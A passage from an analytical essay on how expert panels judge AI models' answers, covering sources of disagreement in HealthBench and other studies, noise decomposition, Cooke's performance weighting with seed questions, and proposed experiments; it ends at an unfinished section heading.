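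Defenders of discussion can reply that factual claims mostly have an answer, regardless of what the panel thinks. The participant who predicted 60 starfish had made a mistake rather than offered a different perspective, and publishing the full range of predictions would only have preserved it. If two of five doctors reject a claim because they remember an old guideline, reporting that 40% of experts call it false makes a settled question look open. An AI judge that gave the claim a 60% chance of being true would get a perfect score for reproducing the doctors' mistake. For claims like this, the experts should exchange sources and judge again.

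This reply is much weaker when the evidence itself is unsettled. *PanCanBench* mentions two studies of depression among people with pancreatic cancer that gave very different rates, and more discussion among the experts would not add evidence. If three of five experts find the higher figure more convincing, marking it as true makes the evidence look more certain than it is. Soares and colleagues similarly advise against pushing for consensus when the purpose is to find out where more research is needed, because doing so can hide differences between experts.

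A "cannot tell" verdict lets experts agree that a question is open. If all five experts on a panel choose it, readers learn more than they would from a three-to-two split between "true" and "false". But experts can also disagree about whether the evidence is sufficient. In *OpenMTB-Audit* (2026), two oncologists reviewed 50 cases from a test of AI advice on cancer treatment. One matched the reference labels in all 50 cases and the other in 34. The second oncologist chose "insufficient information" for only one of the ten cases with that label. The paper suggests that this oncologist may have followed preferred clinical practice instead of the written definitions. If so, a reminder of the definitions might have settled most of the disagreements. If the oncologist had applied the definitions and still found the evidence sufficient, the organisers should publish both verdicts. A one-line reason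 with each verdict would help them distinguish these two cases.

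## Where disagreement between experts comes from

Each remedy described so far suits a different cause of disagreement. A stricter rubric helps if experts read the instructions differently. Weighting helps if some experts judge worse than others, and discussion helps if one expert knows something a colleague has missed. If an expert would have given a different verdict on another day, none of the three helps much, and the organisers can only collect more verdicts and average them. People who favour different remedies therefore disagree partly about how common each cause is, which can be measured.

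### Level, pattern and occasion noise

The usual vocabulary comes from the 2021 book *Noise* by Daniel Kahneman, Olivier Sibony and Cass Sunstein, who divide unwanted variation in professional judgment into three kinds. Level noise is the difference in general severity between experts. Pattern noise is an expert's tendency to judge particular items more harshly or leniently than their general severity would predict. Occasion noise is variation in one expert's judgments of the same item at different times.

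Dr B rejected the claim that people with kidney disease should not take metformin. That verdict could reflect any of three kinds of noise, and we can't tell which from one verdict alone. If Dr B rejects more claims than colleagues do on every subject, that is level noise. If Dr B is strict only about claims on kidney disease, perhaps after treating many kidney patients, it is pattern noise. If Dr B would have accepted the same claim a week earlier, it is occasion noise.

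Level noise is the easiest to see. In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information* (2026), two clinicians and the paper's author judged whether each of the same 50 AI answers was appropriate. The clinicians passed 52% and 70% of the answers, and the author passed 54%. The NewsBench experts' disagreements over strictness are harder to classify, because an expert could be strict about the word "most" and lenient about everything else.

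### Physicians' verdicts in HealthBench

*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas) used these categories to analyse 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians. Each verdict says whether an AI response met one criterion, such as whether it asked for information it needed. The verdicts cover 29,511 cases, each pairing one response with one criterion, and physicians disagreed on 22.5% of these cases.

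They fitted a mixed model, a statistical model that divides the variation in verdicts among several sources:

*y* = *μ* + *a* + *b* + *e*

Here *y* is 1 if the physician decided that the response met the criterion and 0 if not, and *μ* is the overall average, 0.758. The term *a* is how far the physician's average lies above or below *μ*, after adjusting for which criteria the physician judged. The term *b* is the equivalent for the criterion, and *e* is the remainder. The model estimates how much each term varies.

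| Source of variation | Variance | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Physician (*a*) | 0.0043 | 2.4% |
| Criterion (*b*) | 0.0286 | 15.8% |
| Everything else (*e*) | 0.1477 | 81.8% |

The physicians' 2.4% share of the variance is small but not trivial. It corresponds to a standard deviation of 6.6 percentage points in pass rate, so a physician one standard deviation harsher than average would pass about 69% of cases, and one equally lenient would pass about 82%. This gap matters more for a model's overall score than for any one verdict.

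Borgohain and Mariathas treat the remaining 81.8% as pattern and occasion noise combined. This overstates the noise, because their model has no term for the case. If every physician rates one response excellent and another dangerous, that difference is also included in *e*.

The rate of disagreement gives a better estimate. For verdicts scored 0 or 1, the variance between physicians judging the same case is half the share of pairs that disagree. About 22% of pairs disagreed, so that variance is 0.11, or roughly 61% of the total variance. On these figures, differences in severity (level noise) contribute 0.0043 of the 0.11, or about 4%, and pattern and occasion noise contribute the other 96%. At least 23 of the 81.8 percentage points are real differences between cases that the physicians agreed about.

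The main conclusion still holds after this correction, and it suggests that adjusting for severity would do little to reduce splits. When Borgohain and Mariathas removed the votes of seven physicians with unusual records, the share of split cases fell by only 0.06 percentage points. But the result is much weaker evidence about weighting experts by accuracy. Two physicians could each pass 77% of cases, with one passing the right ones and the other the wrong ones. Seed questions would reveal a difference between them that the model would miss.

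The 2.4% covers only differences in the physicians' general severity. Borgohain and Mariathas mention that when their model also allowed each physician to be stricter on some criteria than on others, the new term took half of the share of variance previously attributed to the criterion. This suggests that about 8% of the variance comes from physicians applying particular criteria differently, over three times as much as from general severity. These differences are a stable form of pattern noise, and clearer wording of the criteria might remove some of them.

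### Whether the criteria caused the splits

A second model predicted whether physicians would disagree on a case, rather than whether they would pass it. The criterion explained only 3.6 to 6.9% of the variation in this outcome, depending on the method. A clear criterion can still be hard to meet, so it can affect verdicts without affecting agreement. Physicians disagreed more often on criteria with more evaluative language, but this explained about 1% of the variation.

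Borgohain and Mariathas compared 34 existing criteria without rewriting any, so their data can't establish their conclusion that better rubrics alone will not do much. If all 34 were equally vague, the criterion would explain none of the variation in splits, even if vagueness caused every split. The split rate ranged only from 19% to 30% across seven groups of criteria, which could mean that wording hardly matters or that the criteria share the same weaknesses. A more direct test of revision comes from NewsBench, where agreement on source categories rose after the team revised its guidelines.

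The medical specialty of the question, the length of the response and a numerical summary of the text's meaning also predicted disagreement poorly or not at all, and physicians judging within their apparent specialty were no less likely to disagree. Physicians disagreed more often about responses of middling quality, but this is partly true by definition. The study measured quality by the share of physicians who passed the response, so a response that half of them passed is one they disagreed about. After a correction for this, quality explained about 3% of the variation.

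### Missing context and real uncertainty

The most useful finding concerns the users' questions, some of which physicians had tagged in a separate exercise by the kind of uncertainty involved. "Reducible" uncertainty meant that the question was ambiguous or lacked context, as when someone asks for a safe dose without giving the patient's age. "Irreducible" uncertainty meant that medicine has no settled answer.

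| Uncertainty in the question | Cases | Share on which physicians split |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2,730 | 13.2% |
| Irreducible only | 2,376 | 13.4% |
| Reducible | 3,420 | 28.0% |

Missing context multiplied the odds of experts disagreeing by 2.55. Real medical uncertainty had no detectable effect (odds ratio 1.01, 95% confidence interval 0.82 to 1.25), although a modest effect in either direction is still possible.

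The tags explain only 3.4% of the variation in whether a case splits, and Borgohain and Mariathas infer that most disagreement would remain even with better questions. The percentage is low because 72% of the cases with missing context did not split, so the tag poorly predicts whether any single case will. The number of splits that could be removed is more relevant to an organiser. If missing context caused the whole difference in split rates, and fixing it lowered the rate in the affected cases from 28.0% to 13.2%, the overall rate in this set of cases would fall from 19.2% to 13.3%, removing nearly a third of the splits.

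However, the difference may arise because physicians disagreed about when a chatbot should ask a follow-up question, which the missing facts would not have settled. Criteria about whether a response sought more context had the highest split rate of any group, at 30.0%, and they presumably apply most often to questions that lack context.

Discussion may not resolve the disagreement, because the user left out information that none of the physicians had. The organisers could add the missing information to the question before any model answers it, or add a rule on how models should respond without it.

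The figure for real uncertainty weakens the argument for publishing splits as a guide to unsettled questions. In these cases, a split was more a sign of a badly specified question than of unsettled medical evidence. Physicians can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a response should admit it, and criteria about hedging had the lowest split rate, at 19.2%.

### How far the result applies to facts

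HealthBench is an imperfect guide to panels on factual accuracy. Exactly two physicians judged 94.1% of the cases, so most disagreements are one against one and don't show whether one physician held an unusual view or the profession is evenly divided. No physician judged the same case twice, so pattern noise cannot be separated from occasion noise.

Most of the criteria also required value judgments. Three AI models sorted them into factual, procedural and normative, and by majority vote they classed 70.3% as normative, meaning they concerned what a good response ought to do. The models agreed only moderately (kappa 0.43), so this percentage is rough, but few of the criteria resemble the question "Is this claim true?"

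Physicians seem to agree more when they judge only whether an answer is correct. HealthBench's rates of passing and splitting imply a chance-corrected agreement of about 0.38. In *Evaluating Large Language Model Raters for German Open-Response Clinical Questions*, physicians judged whether answers from five models were correct, and their average kappa was 0.61. They agreed much less about how difficult the questions were, with an alpha of 0.21. The comparison with HealthBench is loose because the questions and physicians differed, but it suggests that a panel rating factual accuracy should expect less pattern noise.

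### Scores near 4 out of 5

In *Evaluating Large Language Models (LLMs) in Financial NLP*, Mohsin (2025) had five chatbots answer ten questions about each of 21 annual reports from large American technology companies. Five raters scored the answers from 1 to 5. For factual accuracy, the intraclass correlation (ICC) ranged from −0.02 to 0.10 across the chatbots, so the raters barely agreed on which of a chatbot's answers were more accurate. The paper calls the raters experts, but their backgrounds were in engineering and language processing, not finance.

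Bunched scores could produce this result even if the raters were careful. The raters' average accuracy scores for each chatbot all lay between 3.71 and 4.57. An ICC is the share of variance in scores that comes from differences between the items, so it is low when the items hardly differ. Suppose the true accuracy of the answers has a standard deviation of 0.2 points, and each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.6. The ICC is then 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.36), or 0.10. If the same raters scored a more varied set of answers, with a standard deviation of 1 point, the ICC would be 1 / (1 + 0.36), or 0.74.

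The way the raters scored may have narrowed the differences further. Each average for factual accuracy is, after rounding, a whole number divided by 21. This is what we would expect if each rater gave a chatbot one score for each of the 21 annual reports, and it would be very unlikely if they had scored all 210 of its answers separately. A single score for ten answers combines good answers with bad ones. Mohsin also computed the ICC separately for each chatbot, which leaves out any agreement about which chatbots were better.

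All five raters put Claude and Gemini in the top two places for accuracy, though two of them had Gemini level with GPT, and four of the five put DeepSeek last. Their average scores therefore contained shared information about the chatbots, even though their individual scores for any one chatbot contained hardly any. This makes bunching of scores a plausible explanation for much of the low ICC. The raters may also have had different ideas of what they were scoring, which would lower agreement. One question, for example, asked which business strategy would suit the company best, and it is unclear what would make an opinion on that factually accurate. The spread of individual scores and the share of exact matches between raters would show how much each explanation contributed.

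The ICC varies widely across other studies. In *Toward safer digital sexual health communication*, two specialists scored the accuracy of 180 chatbot answers with an ICC of 0.79. In *ChatGPT’s and Claude’s responses to patient questions on deep vein thrombosis*, the single-rater ICC for accuracy was 0.28 for ChatGPT and 0.30 for Claude. Bunched scores can even produce an ICC that indicates perfect agreement. *LLMs in Medical Education for Autism Caregivers* reports an ICC of 1.000 for two chatbots because three raters gave identical accuracy scores on all 24 questions, which the paper calls a ceiling effect. If all those scores were the maximum, they had no variance, so the ICC is undefined.

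### When experts judge the same item twice

Intra-rater agreement is the only direct evidence of occasion noise. *Consistency is Key* (Abercrombie, Dinkar and colleagues, 2025) argues that researchers should measure it alongside agreement between raters, because it shows whether a label is stable.

The best data come from outside AI. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists examined the same breast biopsies twice, at least nine months apart. For atypia (abnormal cells that are not cancer), pathologists repeated their own diagnosis only 53% of the time and agreed with each other 43% of the time. Inconsistency within individual pathologists (occasion noise) could therefore account for roughly four fifths of the disagreement between them (47% against 57%). For invasive cancer, the two agreement rates were 92% and 89%, so pathologists disagreed with themselves and with each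 other mainly on the borderline diagnosis.

Borgohain and Mariathas suggest that occasion noise might make up 20 to 40% of HealthBench's residual, but they acknowledge that this is a guess, because reading a slide is a different task from checking a chatbot's answer. Ratings of ambiguous pictures also show both kinds of noise. In *Ambiguous Images With Human Judgments for Robust Visual Event Classification* (2022), people's repeated ratings correlated at 0.79 with their own earlier ones and at about 0.67 with other people's.

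Only a few studies have had experts re-rate AI answers, and all are small. The physicians in Bologna and colleagues' study re-rated only six answers. Smyth and Tsichlaki (2026), in *Exploring LLM-based chatbot effectiveness in answering questions*, had an orthodontist score 60 chatbot answers about jaw surgery, then score 20 of them again after four weeks. For accuracy, kappa was 0.69 between the two occasions and 0.81 between the orthodontist and a second rater on all 60. The orthodontist would be expected to agree with themselves at least as much as with a colleague, so the lower figure probably arose because 20 answers are too few for a precise estimate. The full set also included three refusals that received the lowest score under a rule agreed in advance, which would have made agreement easier.

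The surgeons in *Evaluation of ChatGPT Responses About Sexual Activity After Total Hip Arthroplasty* (Gencer, Arzu and colleagues, 2025) were far more consistent. Three of them scored 24 ChatGPT answers twice, three months apart, with kappas of 0.91, 0.93 and 1.00. Their average scores still ranged from 4.33 to 4.88 out of 5. In this group, lasting differences between surgeons seem to have contributed more to disagreement than chance did.

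The harshest surgeon explained some of the lower scores by saying that ChatGPT should have included pictures, which neither colleague had expected. The scoring scale didn't say whether an answer needed pictures, and one more sentence would have settled it. A statistician who saw only the scores might treat the difference as level noise and adjust for it or reduce that surgeon's weight. Because disagreement can come from a gap in the rubric, it is worth asking experts for their reasons before correcting their scores.

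Some published "intra-rater" figures compare a reviewer's grades for different answers, rather than repeated grades for the same answer. Rossettini, Bargeri and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy of ChatGPT-3.5, ChatGPT-4o, Copilot, Gemini, Claude, and Perplexity*, asked each chatbot the same nine questions three times and had two reviewers grade all the answers. Their intra-rater kappas, from 0.70 to 1.00, compare a reviewer's grades across the three answers to each question, so a low value could mean that the chatbot changed its advice and the reviewer correctly noticed.

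AI judges have occasion noise too. In *Rating Roulette*, the most consistent model on one test gave the same judgment in all three runs only 61.3% of the time. *Test-Retest Reliability of Large Language Models and Their Concordance With Human Experts* found ICCs of at least 0.88 over five runs, but some models had a kappa as low as 0.32. A high ICC therefore does not guarantee identical verdicts. Repeating a judgment costs little when the judge is a model, so there is no good reason to rely on a single run.

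### Slips and lasting differences

Some disagreement disappears when annotators review their labels. For *VariErr NLI* (2024), four annotators labelled the logical relation between the sentences in each of 500 pairs and explained each label. Earlier annotators had disagreed on these pairs. Alpha rose from 0.35 to 0.50 once the four annotators had checked their own labels and withdrawn those they no longer accepted, and to 0.69 after they had checked one another's.

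The first gain probably came from people correcting their own slips. The second could have come from correcting mistakes that only a colleague had noticed, or from the pressure to conform that worries critics of discussion. Even at the end, the average pair of sentences had 1.28 different labels, so some disagreement remained after both steps. A panel on facts could easily copy the first step by showing each expert, before any discussion, only their own verdicts and reasons on the items where the panel disagreed.

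Differences in severity and careless mistakes cannot explain every disagreement. In *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, six clinicians rated how safely chatbots had handled conversations about suicide. In 63 of their 229 disagreements, one clinician chose "best practice" and another "high potential for harm". A clinician who was slightly harsher than another would normally differ by one step, not by the whole scale. The clinicians' overall agreement was fairly steady, at 0.81 after the first 30 conversations and 0.77 after all 90, although check-ins during the rating may have prevented drift.

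### An experiment to separate the kinds of noise

The next step Borgohain and Mariathas name is to show physicians the same cases again in a later session. On a panel checking facts, ten experts could each judge the same 200 claims, then rejudge 40 of them several weeks later, mixed with new ones. *How Humans Help LLMs* (2025) describes repeated items as a way to monitor annotators, and notes that comparing people with themselves removes differences between annotators from the test.

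The organisers would need two rates. *B* is how often two different experts disagree about a claim, and *W* is how often one expert disagrees with their own earlier verdict. For true-or-false verdicts, the calculation is:

- occasion noise = *W* / 2
- level noise = the variance of the experts' severities, from a mixed model
- pattern noise = *B* / 2 − *W* / 2 − level noise

The table applies this to HealthBench, where *B* is about 22% and level noise is 0.0043. The values of *W* are hypothetical because nobody has measured *W*.

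| Experts who contradict themselves (*W*) | Level noise | Pattern noise | Occasion noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 4% | 78% | 18% |
| 10% | 4% | 51% | 45% |
| 18% | 4% | 14% | 82% |

In the first row, most disagreement is stable and has reasons that a rubric or a discussion could address. In the last row, many experts would have changed their verdicts even without a discussion, so the money would be better spent on more verdicts per claim.

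Ten experts repeating 40 claims each would provide 400 pairs of verdicts, enough to estimate a *W* of 10% to within about three percentage points, or somewhat less precisely if most of the reversals occur on the same few claims. The organisers should choose the repeated claims at random, because repeating only those that had split the panel would select the hardest claims and exaggerate occasion noise. They should also keep the rubric and evidence fixed, and give no feedback between sessions. The right interval between sessions is uncertain, because experts who remember their first verdicts will look too consistent, but over many months their knowledge may change as well as their mood.

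A third round could test the remedies. The organisers would randomly assign each claim that still divided the panel to one of three groups. For the first group, the experts would get a clarified rule. For the second, they would discuss their reasons, and for the third, they would just judge again. The studies of discussion by Hemming and colleagues and by Hanea and colleagues lacked a comparison group like the third. Experts could also tick a box whenever they needed information they did not have, which would show whether missing context causes splits on individual claims as well as on whole questions.

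## Whether seed questions predict how well experts judge the rest

Experts' weights come from their scores on seed questions, so weighting is useful only if those scores predict how well the same experts judge the other claims. This needs a different test from asking experts to judge claims again, which can show whether a clearer rule or a discussion helps.

Weights almost always appear to work well when tested on the seed questions used to set them. An expert who gets lucky on ten of these questions receives a high weight, and the same luck then raises the weighted panel's score. Researchers therefore set the weights with some of the seed questions and score the panel on the rest. They can rarely use the questions the panel met to answer, because organisers turn to experts when nobody can observe the answers.

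### Leaving out one question at a time

The decision analyst Robert Clemen raised the problem in 2008. According to Colson and Cooke, who review the early tests, Clemen removed one seed question at a time from each study, recalculated the weights, and used them to predict the missing answer. Performance weights beat equal weights in 9 of 14 studies. If the two methods were equally good, a result at least that favourable would occur 21% of the time. Lin and Cheng then applied the procedure to more of Cooke's studies. They found performance weights significantly better with 28 studies, but found no significant difference with 40. Colson and Cooke distrust these results, partly because some of Lin and Cheng's figures differ greatly from the published ones.

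Cooke mainly objects that leaving out one question at a time is unfair to weighting experts by performance. Suppose one expert gives a coin an 80% chance of landing heads, another gives it 20%, and ten tosses produce five heads and five tails. The tosses fit both forecasts equally well, so each expert gets half the weight and the panel gives heads a 50% chance. If the organisers leave out a tail, the other nine tosses fit the first expert's forecast four times as well as the second's. The first expert then gets 80% of the weight, and the panel gives tails only a 32% chance. If they leave out a head, the panel gives heads only a 32% chance. Equal weighting gives each omitted result a 50% chance, so performance weighting looks about 87 times worse when the methods are compared by the probability they give to all ten results.

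This example is extreme because the tosses split exactly evenly. With seven heads and three tails, the same procedure would favour weighting by a factor of about 1.6. The test is therefore sometimes very unfair to weighting, but not always. It is also erratic, since removing one seed question can change an expert's calibration score by a factor of three or more.

### Holding back a fifth of the questions

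Later tests held back larger groups of seeds. Cooke split the seeds of 13 panels in half and used each half to predict the other. Weighting did better in 20 of the 26 comparisons. Eggstaff and colleagues tried every possible split in 62 studies, and weighting did better in 45 of them.

Colson and Cooke used Eggstaff's program on 33 studies from 2006 to 2015, with 4 to 21 experts and 7 to 17 seeds each. They set the weights with 80% of the seeds, tested them on the other 20%, and averaged the results over every such split. On the seeds used to set the weights, weighting experts by their seed performance beat weighting them equally in 32 of the 33 studies. On held-out seeds it won in 26, which would happen about once in a thousand times if the methods were equally good. Testing only on the seeds that set the weights can mislead. In the "San Diego" study, the performance-weighted panel scored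 0.61 on those seeds and the equally weighted panel 0.36, but on held-out seeds the performance-weighted panel scored less than half as much as the equally weighted one.

Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi (2020), in *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting*, extended the test to 49 studies, and the weighted panel outscored the equally weighted one in 42. The advantage depended mostly on whether the panel had an excellent expert. The weighted panel scored on average 2.1 times as high in studies where the best expert's calibration score was above 0.5, and 1.2 times as high in the others.

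Cooke invented the method and co-wrote both tests, but weighting won 42 times out of 49, which is hard to dismiss. It is less clear what weighting did better.

### Narrower ranges and poorer calibration

The score in these tests is the calibration score times the information score, and the same product sets the experts' weights. Critics say that a method that picks experts for a high product will naturally do well when it is judged by that same product. Holding back some seed questions for testing removes the benefit of luck but does not address this criticism.

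In Colson and Cooke's test, the weighted panels' calibration score on held-out seeds was about 75% of the equally weighted panels', but their information score was about double. The weighted panels still scored higher on the product of the two because their ranges were much narrower.

A short test makes that trade-off look better than it is. A study with ten seed questions has only two left for the test, which is too few to measure calibration well. For example, suppose the two doctors in the worked example of Cooke's method perform in the long run as they did on the ten seeds, with Dr C's 90% ranges containing 80% of the answers and Dr D's containing 40%.

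| | Dr C | Dr D |
|---|---|---|
| Information score | 0.37 | 1.76 |
| Calibration score on the ten seeds | 0.83 | 0.002 |
| Product on the ten seeds | 0.31 | 0.003 |
| Average calibration score on two new questions | 0.48 | 0.20 |
| Average product on two new questions | 0.18 | 0.35 |

Overconfidence severely lowers Dr D's score when there are ten questions. With only two, Dr D scores twice as high as Dr C, because overconfidence raises the information score and barely lowers the calibration score.

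Cooke and colleagues report average calibration scores on held-out seed questions of 0.54 for equal weights and 0.43 for performance weights, and call the penalty modest. On a two-question test, a score of 0.54 is typical of 90% ranges that contain about 88% of the answers, and 0.43 is typical of 90% ranges that contain about 75%. This conversion is rough because the number of held-out seeds varied and because medians that are consistently too high or too low would also reduce the score. Still, the difference might be important to someone who needs the truth to fall inside the range.

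Other measures also favour weighting, though less clearly. Clemen suggested measuring how close the panel's median comes to the true value, and the weighted panel's median was closer in 74% of Eggstaff's 75 million held-out predictions. Those predictions are not independent, because they all come from repeated splits of the same 62 studies. Cooke and colleagues found that the medians of weighted panels were about 13% closer to the truth than those of equally weighted panels, apparently on the same seeds that had set the weights. Colson and Cooke reply that the Classical Model aims for informative and well-calibrated ranges, not accurate medians. That is a fair description of its purpose, but the accuracy of the median still matters to a panel that needs single answers.

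### Evidence from ecology and forecasting

Researchers who did not invent the method report smaller benefits. Hemming, Hanea and colleagues applied Cooke's weights to the eight groups' predictions from the Great Barrier Reef experiment in *Weighting and Aggregating Expert Ecological Judgements*. The median calibration score was 0.36 with equal weights and no higher with any of four versions of performance weights. Three of the four versions did give more informative ranges, with median information scores of about 1.6 to 1.7, compared with 1.14 for equal weights.

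Weighting did not improve calibration even on the 13 questions used to set the weights, where it had an advantage. Hemming and colleagues note that they did not test the weights on other questions, and they conclude that weighting can help but is not guaranteed to.

Many panels have no seed questions. Hanea, Wilkinson and colleagues (2021), in *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, tried to weight people by signs of good judgment instead. They compared 21 ways of combining probabilities. Some gave more weight to people who stated narrower ranges, changed their minds after discussion, wrote longer comments, gave more reasons or did better on a quiz about statistics and research methods. They tested these methods on predictions about whether 25 social science findings would replicate and on two sets of forecasts of world events.

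Most methods beat the simple average, but the differences were small. On the replication data, where all 21 could be compared, average Brier scores ran from 0.11 to 0.15. The method that did best overall weights everyone equally and then moves the average away from 50%, so that on the replication data an average of 70% becomes about 94%. Hanea and colleagues chose the size of this adjustment using the known outcomes, which gave the method an unfair advantage. The adjustment would also reduce accuracy on a panel whose average is often on the wrong side of 50%. Hanea and colleagues say it is unclear whether weighting by such signs is worthwhile, or whether a quiz justifies the extra work for participants.

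### Seeds that share a cause

Even a large set of seeds can provide little evidence if the answers depend on the same events. Calleo gives the example of a study of political violence in which eight of the 21 seeds asked for the number of terrorist attacks in 2016, each in a different region. An unexpected worldwide surge would push many of the answers above an expert's ranges, and the calibration score would count the failure to foresee that surge as many separate mistakes.

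In Calleo's simulations, many well-calibrated experts scored poorly when the seed questions had a common cause, and adding more seeds of the same kind made this worse. Such experts should get a calibration score below 0.05 about 5% of the time. They did so 26% of the time with 30 seeds and fairly strong dependence between them, and 68% of the time in the worst case, with 100 seeds.

Calleo estimates the effective number of seeds, which is how many independent questions would provide the same amount of information. This is the actual number of seeds divided by a "design effect", which measures how much more an expert's results vary by chance than they would if the questions were independent. To estimate the design effect, Calleo checks whether answers to seeds about the same region, period or type of quantity tend to fall in similar parts of an expert's ranges. The 21 seeds on political violence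 had a design effect of 1.93, so their effective number was about 11. In two other studies, the effective number was about 13 for 18 seeds and about 11 for 20 seeds. Different assumptions about the dependence between seeds gave effective numbers from about 8 to 15 across the three studies.

Analysts can use the effective number of seeds instead of the actual number when calculating the calibration score. If Dr C and Dr D's ten seeds had an effective number of only five, Dr D's score would rise from 0.002 to 0.06, and Dr D's share of the weight would rise from 1% to about 23%. Dr D would still look overconfident, but there would no longer be enough evidence to justify ignoring all of Dr D's answers.

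Shared causes also weaken the held-out tests. If the organisers split related seeds at random, an expert who happened to foresee the surge will do well on both parts. Calleo recommends keeping related seeds in the same part, which Colson and Cooke did not do.

Calleo also simulated panels of eight experts with 20 seeds and tested the weights on 40 new questions, using a proper scoring rule instead of Cooke's product. The usual weights, which exclude experts below an optimised cut-off, produced errors ranging from 6% lower to 1% higher than equal weighting did. Without the cut-off, performance weights reduced the error by 16 to 19%. The cut-off had left nearly all the weight with one or two experts, which wasted what the others knew. Correcting the scores for shared causes did not improve the weights.

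The simulated experts differed in skill, so these results can't show how much real experts differ. But they suggest that organisers who use weights should skip the cut-off.

### What carries over to true-or-false verdicts

None of these studies had experts judge claims made by AI models. Hanea and colleagues note that the evidence for performance weights comes from estimates of quantities, and that probabilities of events require many more seed questions. In their earlier study of a forecasting tournament, which used probabilities, Cooke's weights brought only a small, statistically insignificant improvement.

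In Cooke's studies, the main benefit of weighting experts was that it narrowed the range of the panel's answers. Verdicts of "true" or "false" have no range, so they can't benefit in this way. If the experts give probabilities instead, weighting could move the panel's answers closer to 0 or 100%, but the panel can do that without seed questions by shifting its average further from 50%.

Cooke objects to adding up Brier scores, the natural way to score probability judgments. An expert who gives every coin toss a 50% chance of heads gets the same total whether the coin lands heads 50 times in 100 or every time. This is a serious flaw if the aim is to check whether stated probabilities match real frequencies. It matters less for a panel rating factual claims, because an expert who says 50% about every claim is equally unhelpful whether half the claims are true or all of them are.

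Shared causes are just as much a problem for seed questions. Suppose 20 planted errors come from four medical guidelines, five from each. A doctor who missed the latest update to one guideline will probably miss several of its five errors. If results within each group correlate at 0.5, the design effect is 1 + 4 × 0.5 = 3, and the 20 errors give about as much information as seven independent ones. Drawing each planted error from a different source avoids this.

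### When experts are about equally good

Differences in how severely experts grade overall explained only 2.4% of the variation in HealthBench's verdicts, but equally severe experts can still differ in accuracy. Weighting experts' ratings by accuracy is useful only if those differences are large and stable.

Cooke and colleagues tested whether experts' differences in skill were more than noise. For each question, they randomly reassigned a panel's answers among imaginary experts, which kept the answers but removed any lasting difference between people. They did this 1,000 times for each of the 49 panels. The real panel's average calibration score beat 95% of the shuffled versions in 20 panels, compared with the two or three expected if the differences were only noise.

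They estimate that noise alone might explain the differences between experts in about a fifth of the 49 panels, because the panels' p-values add up to 10.64. But p-values average 0.5 when there is only noise, so as many as 21 noise-only panels could produce that total. Even on the higher estimate, experts in most panels really differed in their ability to state ranges for unknown quantities, but that ability may have little to do with spotting a false claim.

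If experts are equally accurate, weighting can only make the panel less accurate. Suppose three experts are each right on 80% of claims and err independently. Their majority verdict is right on 89.6%. Now suppose the organisers give each expert 20 seeds and use log-odds weights, adding one imaginary right answer and one imaginary wrong answer to each record. In about one panel in five, luck alone will give one expert more weight than the other two combined. The panel's verdict is then always that expert's, so it is right on only 80% of claims. The average loss over all panels is about two percentage points. In the earlier example of one expert at 90% and two at 70%, perfectly estimated weights gained just over three points. Weighting is therefore probably not worthwhile unless the organisers expect large differences in accuracy or can supply many seeds.

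### Panels from several fields

Seed scores are harder to use when a panel includes experts from different fields. A lawyer who catches 90% of planted errors in legal claims has shown knowledge of the law and care in checking. That lawyer might be just as careful with a medical claim but couldn't rely on legal knowledge to judge it. Hemming and colleagues say research is still needed on how far seed questions can differ from the real questions and still predict performance. Hanea and colleagues' replication study provides limited evidence on this. Its quiz tested related knowledge instead of the task itself, and quiz scores correlated only weakly with accuracy.

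Scores from different fields are not comparable, since a doctor with 80% may have faced harder seed questions than a lawyer with 90%. This doesn't matter if only doctors judge the medical claims and only lawyers the legal ones, because weights matter only among people who judge the same claim, and the organisers can set them separately in each field. But every field then needs its own seed questions. A panel covering five fields with 20 questions each needs 100, and still has only rough estimates of each expert's accuracy.

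If a lawyer and a doctor both judge a claim about medical negligence, their scores on seed questions from their own fields are not a good guide to how much weight each should get. Seed questions about medical negligence would be better. Without them, weighting the two experts equally is safer than comparing their scores on unrelated tests.

### An experiment on weighting for AI claims

A direct test would need AI claims with known answers from at least three fields, such as medicine, law and history. Some could be planted errors and unaltered true claims. Others should be claims whose answers become known only after the experts have judged them, since a panel is most useful where nobody can look up the answer. Twelve experts in each field would judge 1,300 claims from their own field, plus a smaller set from the other two.

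The organisers would set the weights using 100 claims per field and test them on the other 1,200, keeping claims from the same source or about the same event in the same set. Before seeing any verdicts, they would publish the rules for four methods: equal weights, log-odds weights, log-odds weights with a cut-off, and equal weights after removing only clearly unreliable experts. Twelve experts can form 220 panels of three, so the result would not depend on one unusual panel. The organisers would measure the share of false claims that each panel catches and the share of true claims it wrongly rejects.

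The experiment needs this many claims because weighted and simple majority verdicts will usually agree. Suppose they differ on 6% of claims, and the weighted verdict is right on two thirds of those. Weighting then improves accuracy by two percentage points, and an 80% chance of detecting that gain requires about 1,200 test claims. Claims from the experts' own fields would take 15,600 verdicts per field, or 46,800 for all three, and the smaller sets from other fields would add more. For comparison, HealthBench's physicians gave about 61,000.

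If weights improved verdicts on new claims in the same field but not in the other two, organisers would need to set weights separately for each field. If weights helped across fields, general care in checking would matter more than specialist knowledge, and organisers could use one set of seed questions for everyone on a mixed panel. If removing unreliable experts worked as well as weighting, a short screening test would be enough.

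## Whether agreement shows that the panel is right

Without seed questions, a panel has little evidence for its verdicts beyond the experts' agreement, and a shared mistake can raise that agreement. Suppose three doctors judge 100 claims from a model. Ten claims state a dose that a guideline changed last year, and all ten are true because the model gives the new dose. The doctors are unanimous and right on the other 90 claims, of which 80 are true and 10 are false. The table compares a panel in which one doctor still relies on the old guideline with one in which all three do.

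| | One doctor out of date | All three out of date |
|---|---|---|
| Average agreement between pairs of doctors | 93% | 100% |
| Krippendorff's alpha | 0.71 | 1.00 |
| Randolph's kappa | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.91 | 1.00 |
| Majority verdicts that are right | 100% | 90% |

Every measure of agreement is now at its maximum, but the panel gets ten claims wrong. Looking up the guideline would reveal these errors, whereas adding a fourth doctor with the same training would not. To find out how often panels are wrong, someone has to check their verdicts against sources.

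### How often verdicts fail a check

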